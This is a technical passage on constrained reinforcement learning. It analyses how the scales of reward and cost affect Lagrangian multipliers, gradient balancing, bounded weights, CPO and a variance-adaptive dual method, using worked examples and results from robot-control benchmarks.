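The cost model was never trained on the unsafe event, so it predicts zero cost for both actions. The policy update scores each action as reward minus λ times predicted cost. For every λ, the safe action scores 0 and the unsafe action scores 1, so the policy chooses the unsafe action. Its measured cost is 1, and the multiplier update adds η to λ. The same thing happens at every later update.

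No choice of units changes this, because the two predicted costs are equal. Multiplying them by any constant leaves them equal, and centering makes both zero, so standardizing can't separate them. A larger η only makes λ grow faster. A badly scaled difference could be corrected. If the model had predicted a cost of even 0.01 for the unsafe action, any λ above 100 would have made the safe action better.

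*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same failure for a cost critic that gives every action in a state the same value. Changing the policy then has no effect on the predicted cost, so if that cost is above the limit, the multiplier tends to infinity. If the predictions differ only because of the critic's errors, a growing multiplier pushes the policy in arbitrary directions.

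This failure can look like a slow multiplier, since in both cases λ keeps rising while the cost stays above the limit. Training with a moderate fixed penalty can distinguish the two. In the StarCraft battle, raising λ from 0 to 1 cut losses from 5.28 to 1.75, so the predicted costs did steer the policy toward safer behavior. If losses hadn't fallen, the cost model would have needed more examples of the events it was missing. The penalty has to be moderate because at λ = 5 the same cost model produced agents that avoided fighting and incurred the maximum cost.

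## Balancing gradients and bounding the weights

Standardizing advantages balances reward and cost only indirectly. Policy updates follow gradients, and two signals with equal standard deviations can still produce gradients of very different lengths. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Other researchers limit the total weight on the two signals, or solve for a new multiplier at every policy update.

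### Equal lengths for the two gradients

The balancing method multiplies the cost gradient by

β = ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖,

where ‖·‖ is a gradient's length. The policy then follows

(∇J_R − λβ∇J_C)/(1 + λ).

If the reward gradient has length 8 and the cost gradient has length 0.5, β is 16. At λ = 1, both terms then have length 8 before the division.

Suppose the environment multiplies rewards by ρ and costs by a. The measured ratio becomes (ρ/a)β₀, where β₀ is the ratio in original units, and the raw-unit penalty weight is

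w = λ × (ρ/a)β₀ × (a/ρ) = λβ₀.

Balancing the gradients cancels both scales, but the multiplier update still adds ηa(J_C − d) to λ. The effective dual step size is therefore ηaβ₀, compared with ηa²/ρ without balancing. It no longer depends on the reward scale, but one of the two factors of a remains, so making costs ten times as large makes the penalty respond ten times faster instead of a hundred times. Dividing the violation by the limit would remove the remaining factor, as would updating λ with Adam as long as the violation keeps its sign and size.

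Balancing also gives the multiplier a natural target. At an optimum where the constraint is active, the policy can't improve the Lagrangian any further, so

∇J_R = λ⋆∇J_C.

Taking the norm of both sides gives λ⋆ = β₀, so the correct weight is w = β₀. Since w = λβ₀, the balanced multiplier is 1 for every task and every limit, provided the gradients are exact and neither is zero. The exchange rate is now in β, so a user who wants points of reward per hazard step has to log λβ instead of λ.

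This convenience has a price, which the one-number example from the second section makes visible. There J_R = −(x − 2)²/2, J_C = x and the limit is 1. The reward's slope is 2 − x and the cost's slope is 1, so β = 2 − x for any x below 2. Leaving out the division by 1 + λ, the balanced policy update is

dx/dt = (2 − x) − λ(2 − x) = (1 − λ)(2 − x).

With u = x − 1 and dλ/dt = κu, where κ is now ηa, small deviations from the optimum obey

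u″ + κu = 0.

The unbalanced version had an extra term u′ that damped the oscillation. This term came from the reward's slope, which pushes x back towards its current optimum. Under balancing, the penalty scales with that slope, so the damping cancels and x oscillates around the limit indefinitely. Adding a term proportional to the current violation, as Stooke and colleagues' controller does, restores damping. Averaging β over time also restores it in this example, because the average lags behind x.

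### Runs with rescaled rewards

In the PointGoal1 test mentioned in the first section, Stooke and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the cost limit at 25. PointGoal1 is the Point robot's Goal task at its first level of difficulty. The controller had a gain of 0.001 on the running sum of violations and 0.1 on the current violation. The first gain plays the role of η.

Without balancing, the runs with tenfold rewards behaved like runs with one-tenth the controller gains. The three multipliers were almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the largest had not reached its full value when training ended. With balancing, the curves for cost, return and λ were nearly identical across the hundredfold range of rewards.

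In further runs, Stooke and colleagues used only the running sum and also varied the gain. They tested PointGoal1 and DoggoGoal2, the crowded task for the four-legged robot, with a limit of 50. Unbalanced runs learned in the same way when the gain grew in proportion to the reward, from 0.001 at a tenth of the normal reward size to 0.01 at normal size and 0.1 at ten times normal size. This is the conversion ηρ/a² with a held fixed. Balanced runs needed no conversion, since each gain gave roughly the same learning curves at all three reward scales.

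They also tried a ratio based on behavior instead of gradient length. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. The numerator is the divergence between the current policy and the one that an update on reward alone would produce, and the denominator is the same divergence for an update on cost alone. This ratio also worked, but its learning curves were less uniform.

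The formula may be part of the reason. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the step's length. Under plain gradient ascent, multiplying the rewards by ten would therefore raise this ratio a hundredfold, when a tenfold increase is needed. Taking the square root would correct that. Adam complicates the comparison because it already removes much of the gradient's scale from each step.

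The evidence for reward scaling is good, although it comes from two tasks. The derivation predicts that balancing only partly works for cost scaling, but Stooke and colleagues never varied the cost scale. Their hyperparameters include a fixed cost scaling of 1/10, but they don't explain where it applies, which anyone copying the gains into other software needs to know. If it applies to both the policy's costs and the violation, a gain of 0.001 corresponds to 0.0001 in original units in a balanced run and 0.00001 in an unbalanced one. If it applies only to the policy's costs, the gain corresponds to 0.001 and 0.0001, respectively.

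Spoor and colleagues' fixed multipliers, which come from runs with the same gradient ratio, are a rough check on the prediction that the multiplier is 1 at any limit. At a limit of 25, six of the eight were fairly close to 1, but those for Goal and Button were 2.31 and 4.33. The multipliers also rose at tighter limits.

### Noisy and vanishing gradients

An agent never observes the true gradients, only estimates from a batch. If the noise is independent of the true gradient, the squared length of an estimate is on average

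(true length)² + (typical noise length)².

Noise therefore makes both gradients look longer than they are, and it distorts their ratio most when one of them is weak. Suppose the true lengths are 1 for reward and 0.1 for cost, so β should be 10. If the noise has length 1 for reward and 0.5 for cost, the measured lengths are about 1.41 and 0.51, and β comes out as 2.8. The multiplier then settles at about 3.6 instead of 1. Averaging β over many batches reduces its variance but not this bias, because the measured lengths are too long in every batch. Averaging the gradients before measuring them would reduce the bias.

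Scale invariance still holds when the gradients are noisy, because multiplying rewards by ten also multiplies the noise in their gradient by ten, but the target of 1 is no longer met.

Spoor and colleagues' experiments suggest that the noise is substantial. With exact gradients, a fixed multiplier other than 1 could not hold a policy at an intermediate trade-off. The two terms would have different lengths, so they could not cancel. The policy would keep moving until the reward gradient vanished or the policy reached some other boundary. Yet in the experiments, fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 produced a fairly smooth range of trade-offs. Noise would also explain why tighter limits needed larger multipliers, because the cost gradient carries less signal when costs are rarer. Incomplete training is another possible explanation.

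Balancing causes the most trouble when the cost gradient is close to zero. If a batch contains no hazard steps and the cost critic predicts nearly the same cost everywhere, ‖∇J_C‖ is very small and β is very large. The balanced cost term still has length λ‖∇J_R‖, but its direction comes mostly from error. Dividing cost advantages by a small σ_C causes the same problem.

Stooke and colleagues smooth β with an exponential moving average that keeps 0.9 of the old value at each update, but a single unusual batch can still distort it. If one batch has a cost gradient a hundred times shorter than usual, its β is a hundred times too large, and the average jumps to 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 times its proper value. It then takes another 22 updates to fall below twice the proper value. Averaging the reward and cost gradient lengths separately and then dividing would be much safer. In the same example, the average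 cost length would fall only to 0.901 of its usual value, so β would rise by 11%. A cap on β would also help, but it would have to scale with ρ/a.

A vanishing reward gradient causes the opposite problem. If a policy already maximizes reward when the constraint is added, β starts near zero, so even a large λ barely penalizes cost. In the one-number example, a run that starts exactly at x = 2 never moves. Gradient noise would move a real policy, but perhaps slowly.

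### Limits on the total weight

The division by 1 + λ in the policy update has a different purpose from β. Stooke and colleagues added it because a large λ can change the policy's parameters too much in one update. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the unbalanced update becomes

(1 − u)∇J_R − u∇J_C,

so the two weights always add up to 1. Their ratio is still λ.

The Point robot has an exchange rate of about 1, so multiplying its rewards by 0.01 or 100 changes the required multiplier to about 0.01 or 100, respectively. The table assumes a plain update with η = 0.01, starting from λ = 0, and a constant excess of 35 hazard steps. The size of the policy gradient is relative to ∇J_R − ∇J_C in original units.

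| | Rewards × 0.01 | Original rewards | Rewards × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier needed | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Correct weights on reward and cost | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.01 and 0.99 |
| Weights after one multiplier update | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.74 and 0.26 |
| Multiplier updates needed | 1, which overshoots 35-fold | 3 | 286 |
| Size of policy gradient, undivided | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
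| Size of policy gradient, divided | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The last two rows show the benefit of the division, which keeps the size factor below 1. Without it, rewards a hundred times larger would lead to policy gradients a hundred times larger. But the division can't enlarge a gradient that is too small, and it doesn't change how many updates λ needs. After one update, the penalty per hazard step in original units is 35 points for the robot with small rewards and 0.0035 for the robot with large rewards.

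The division also has to stay out of the multiplier update. Minimizing the whole bounded objective, (J_R − λ(J_C − d))/(1 + λ), over λ gives an update that raises λ whenever

J_C − d + J_R > 0.

If the return stayed at 20 and the limit were 25, λ would keep rising until the cost fell to 5. With rewards ten times larger, the cost would have to fall to −175, which no policy can reach. The limit the algorithm enforces would therefore depend on the reward scale.

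Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, avoid this by computing the multiplier's gradient only from the constraint term. Their problem reverses the usual roles. Controllers for simulated robots often switch rapidly between extreme forces, which would wear out a real machine, so the agent minimizes control effort while keeping its reward above a floor. The multiplier belongs to the reward, and the policy maximizes

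(e^z(Q_R − V) − Q_C)/(e^z + 1),

where Q_R and Q_C are predicted reward and cost, V is the floor and e^z is the multiplier. An untrained agent is usually below the floor, which would make an unbounded multiplier grow very large before the agent learns the task. Bohez and colleagues start z at its upper limit instead, so the policy learns from reward first and attends to effort later.

They set that upper limit by requiring 1/(e^z + 1) to equal a small number ε. Whether the limit is high enough depends on the problem's units. If ε is 0.01, the largest possible multiplier is 99, which is slightly too small for a problem that needs 100. Dividing the rewards and their floor by ten would also make the limit too small for a problem that originally needed 20, since that problem would then need 200. On their benchmark tasks, the reward was always between 0 and 1 per step and the floor was 0.9, so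 at least the reward was on a known scale.

Roy and colleagues extend the idea to several constraints with a softmax:

λ_k = e^(z_k)/(e^(a₀) + Σ_j e^(z_j)).

Here z_k is the learned parameter for constraint k, and a₀ sets the reward's share. The reward's weight, λ₀, is what remains after the constraints take theirs. The ratio λ_k/λ₀ is e^(z_k − a₀), so with one constraint, λ_k is again a multiplier divided by one plus itself. A ratio of 100 needs z_k − a₀ = 4.6, and a ratio of 0.01 needs −4.6. The formula also keeps every z_k at zero or above. With a₀ = 0, no cost could have less weight than the reward, so the weights could not reach a required ratio of 0.01.

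To test the stability of this scheme, they gave an agent an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, and after 7.5 million steps replaced it with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. With ordinary multipliers, λ kept growing, the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. With the softmax, the multiplier and the critic's loss stayed bounded and training remained stable. This is strong evidence for bounding the weights when a constraint may take a long time to satisfy, but the cost was an indicator whose scale never changed, so the experiment didn't test the effect of units.

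When the weights share a fixed total, having many constraints can leave the reward with little weight. If each of five constraints has e² ≈ 7.4 times the reward's weight, the reward gets 1/(1 + 5 × 7.4), or 2.6%, of the total. Roy and colleagues' agent learned to satisfy five constraints at once but failed at its navigation task. They then added a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent fell short of this, the new constraint's multiplier could replace λ₀ as the weight on the reward whenever it was larger. With this change, the agent reached its goals and satisfied the constraints.

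### Solving for the multiplier at every update

A learned multiplier depends on scale partly because it has to move from its starting value to λ⋆ in steps of a fixed size. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced CPO, which instead computes its multipliers from scratch at each update so that every new policy meets the constraint, not just the final one.

Each update asks for the best policy near the current one. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, state the problem as maximizing the expected reward advantage while the predicted cost stays within the limit and the KL divergence from the old policy stays below δ. In practice CPO approximates the reward and cost by straight lines and the divergence by a quadratic. Let x be the change in the policy's parameters, G_R and G_C the two gradients, g = J_C − d the violation and H the matrix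 of the quadratic. CPO then chooses x to

maximize G_R·x, subject to g + G_C·x ≤ 0 and ½x·Hx ≤ δ.

The solution has the form

x = H⁻¹(G_R − λG_C)/μ,

where μ is a second multiplier, for the limit on KL divergence. If the cost constraint is active, substituting x into g + G_C·x = 0 gives

λ = (μg + G_C·H⁻¹G_R)/(G_C·H⁻¹G_C),

or zero if this is negative. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) gives the same formula for the case where H is the identity matrix.

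Multiplying rewards by ρ changes the objective to ρG_R·x, which has its maximum at the same x. Multiplying costs and their limit by a changes the cost constraint to a(g + G_C·x) ≤ 0, which allows the same steps as before. The step x is therefore unchanged. In the formulas, μ is multiplied by ρ and λ by ρ/a, which matches the change in units.

For example, let H be the identity, let the longest allowed step be 0.1, and suppose the policy is exactly at its limit with G_R = (1, 1) and G_C = (1, 0). Then λ = 1 and x = (0, 0.1), a step that raises reward and leaves cost unchanged. Multiplying rewards by 10 and costs by 0.04 changes the gradients to (10, 10) and (0.04, 0). λ becomes 0.4/0.0016 = 250, but x is still (0, 0.1).

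The same argument applies to several constraints with different units, because each can have its own factor a. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) finds all the multipliers together with a standard convex solver. With this method, the delivery robot from the previous section, whose collisions are measured in fractions and energy in units, would not need a shared dual step size.

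Sometimes no allowed step can meet the limit, or the approximations fail and the new policy violates it. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) describes the usual remedies. A line search shortens the step, and with a single constraint a recovery step can ignore reward and only lower cost:

x = −√(2δ/(G_C·H⁻¹G_C)) H⁻¹G_C.

Multiplying G_C by a leaves this unchanged too, since the square root shrinks by the same factor.

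Scale can still matter in an implementation. The critics have to learn targets whose size depends on ρ and a, and a poor cost critic gives a poor G_C. Fixed numerical tolerances can also make the result depend on scale. If the code treats a cost gradient shorter than some constant as zero, scaling the costs down far enough switches the constraint off.

Standardizing the cost advantages is a more serious mistake in CPO than in a Lagrangian method. It divides G_C by σ_C but leaves the violation g alone, so the constraint becomes

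g + G_C·x/σ_C ≤ 0.

With σ_C = 0.1 and an excess of 5 hazard steps, a policy update that lowers cost by only 0.5 appears to remove the whole excess. A learned multiplier would compensate for this factor of ten, but CPO needs g and G_C to be in the same units. Combining a discounted cost gradient with an undiscounted violation causes a similar error.

Scale independence doesn't guarantee good results, either. Milosevic and colleagues trained several algorithms for 10 million steps on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds each. The table shows average final returns, with costs in parentheses. PID is Stooke and colleagues' three-term controller combined with PPO.

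| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,106 (25.1) | 3,210 (28.9) | 3,205 (26.2) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,824 (23.1) | 3,033 (23.2) | 3,036 (26.5) |
| Humanoid | 5,569 (16.2) | 5,814 (12.7) | 5,877 (20.3) |
| Hopper | 1,696 (25.7) | 240 (38.8) | 1,657 (18.6) |
| CarButton | 1.1 (33.5) | 0.3 (39.2) | −1.2 (23.8) |
| PointGoal | 20.4 (28.2) | 9.4 (22.5) | 6.1 (21.8) |
| RacecarCircle | 29.8 (23.1) | 30.9 (31.7) | 8.1 (33.3) |
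| PointPush | 0.7 (28.9) | 0.6 (18.2) | 1.0 (22.8) |

CPO's average cost was within the limit on three tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's on four and PID's on five. So although CPO in theory enforces the constraint at every update, it met the limit no more often than the methods with learned multipliers. CPO did avoid the very low returns that PPO-Lagrangian had on Hopper and PID had on RacecarCircle. None of these runs varied the units of reward or cost, so they don't test CPO's main advantage for scaling.

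Milosevic and colleagues' own algorithm replaces the multiplier with an exact penalty (described in the second section) on predicted cost above a moving threshold. They use a coefficient of 30 for all eight tasks. That is well above an optimal multiplier of 1, but it would be too small if a change of units raised that multiplier to 250.

CPO requires a lot of computation for large networks, and versions that need less tend to bring the scale problem back. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) starts from an optimization problem similar to CPO's but finds the exact multipliers impractical to compute when there are many states and actions. Instead, it changes the cost multiplier by a learning rate times the violation before each policy update. This is the plain update again, and someone has to choose its dual step size. The method also has a temperature that determines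 how strongly the policy responds to advantages. If the temperature is fixed, multiplying rewards by ten has the same effect on the reward term as dividing the temperature by ten.

### A multiplier that responds to cost variance

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also compute a new multiplier from each batch, but keep the ordinary PPO or SAC policy update. Simply minimizing the Lagrangian over λ for a fixed policy would not work. The answer would be zero whenever the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value whenever it is above. They smooth this switch by choosing the λ between 0 and λ_max that minimizes

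τ ln E[e^((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − J_C) + λ²/(2B).

R and C are an episode's total reward and cost, τ is a temperature, and B is a regularization parameter, which Yu and colleagues call β. A simple search finds the minimum, so there is no dual step size. Unless λ is at one of its bounds, it satisfies

λ = B(J_C + m − d),

where m is a weighted average of the episodes' costs. Each episode's weight is proportional to e^((R − λC)/τ), which favors episodes that did well after the penalty.

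If every episode has the same cost c, then m = c and λ = B(2c − d), so the penalty begins when the cost reaches half the limit d. With the default B = 0.1 and a limit of 25, λ is 2.5 when the cost is at the limit. If a task needs a smaller multiplier, its cost will settle below the limit. The PPO version's final costs on five simulated-robot tasks are consistent with this, ranging from 14.2 to 20.4.

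The variance of cost determines how strongly λ reacts. If J_C + m rises by a small amount D at the old multiplier, λ rises by

BD/(1 + BV),

where V is the weighted variance of episode costs divided by τ. When all episodes cost the same, V is zero and one extra unit of cost signal raises λ by 0.1. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 10 and τ is 1, V is 100 and the same change raises λ by only 0.009.

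This variance term can cancel the cost scale. When BV is much larger than 1, λ changes by about D/V. Multiplying costs by a multiplies D by a and V by a², so λ moves 1/a times as far and w moves exactly as before. When BV is small, the cancellation fails. Substituting λ = ρw/a into the full objective gives the general rule: rescaling is equivalent to replacing

- B by Ba²/ρ
- τ by τ/ρ
- λ_max by λ_max·a/ρ

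The first line contains the same a²/ρ as the plain multiplier update, with B in the place of η.

On the running tasks, the variance term was probably small. Returns there are around 3,000 and τ is 1, so an episode whose penalized return is 10 points higher than another's gets 22,000 times the weight. One episode then dominates the weighted average, which leaves little variance. Raising τ to 1.5 or 2 on the Ant task hardly changed the average movement of λ, which also suggests the term had little influence.

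A bad choice of scale has a more lasting effect here than with a learned multiplier. Suppose we divide costs and their limit by 10, which reduces B to 0.001 in the original units. If every episode of the Point robot has 60 hazard steps, w is 0.001 × (60 + 60 − 25) = 0.095, although the robot needs a weight of about 1. A learned multiplier would rise slowly in these units, but it would keep rising as long as the violation lasted. Because w depends only on the current batch, it stays at 0.095 until the cost changes.

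The method performed well in its original units. On Ant, the PPO version had almost the same return as PPO-Lagrangian (3,200 against 3,206), but it was over the limit in 6.7% of logged updates instead of 38.7%. Starting the penalty earlier explains only part of this reduction. A variant that also began penalizing at half the limit, but didn't use the current average cost, was over the limit in 24.8% of updates.

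Yu and colleagues used the same B, τ and λ_max on HASARD, a benchmark of first-person visual tasks with budgets of 5 or 50. The average cost stayed within the budget in all 18 settings, and returns ranged from about 3 to 243. One set of defaults can therefore work for quite different tasks, although the cost was sometimes far below the budget, such as 12.8 against 50.

They did not rescale rewards or costs, but they varied B on Ant from 0.1 to 5. Apart from the cap on λ, this is equivalent to making costs up to seven times as large. Average costs stayed below 25 throughout, and returns ranged from 3,089 to 3,200. They did not test values below 0.1, which correspond to smaller cost units and for which the formula predicts lasting violations.
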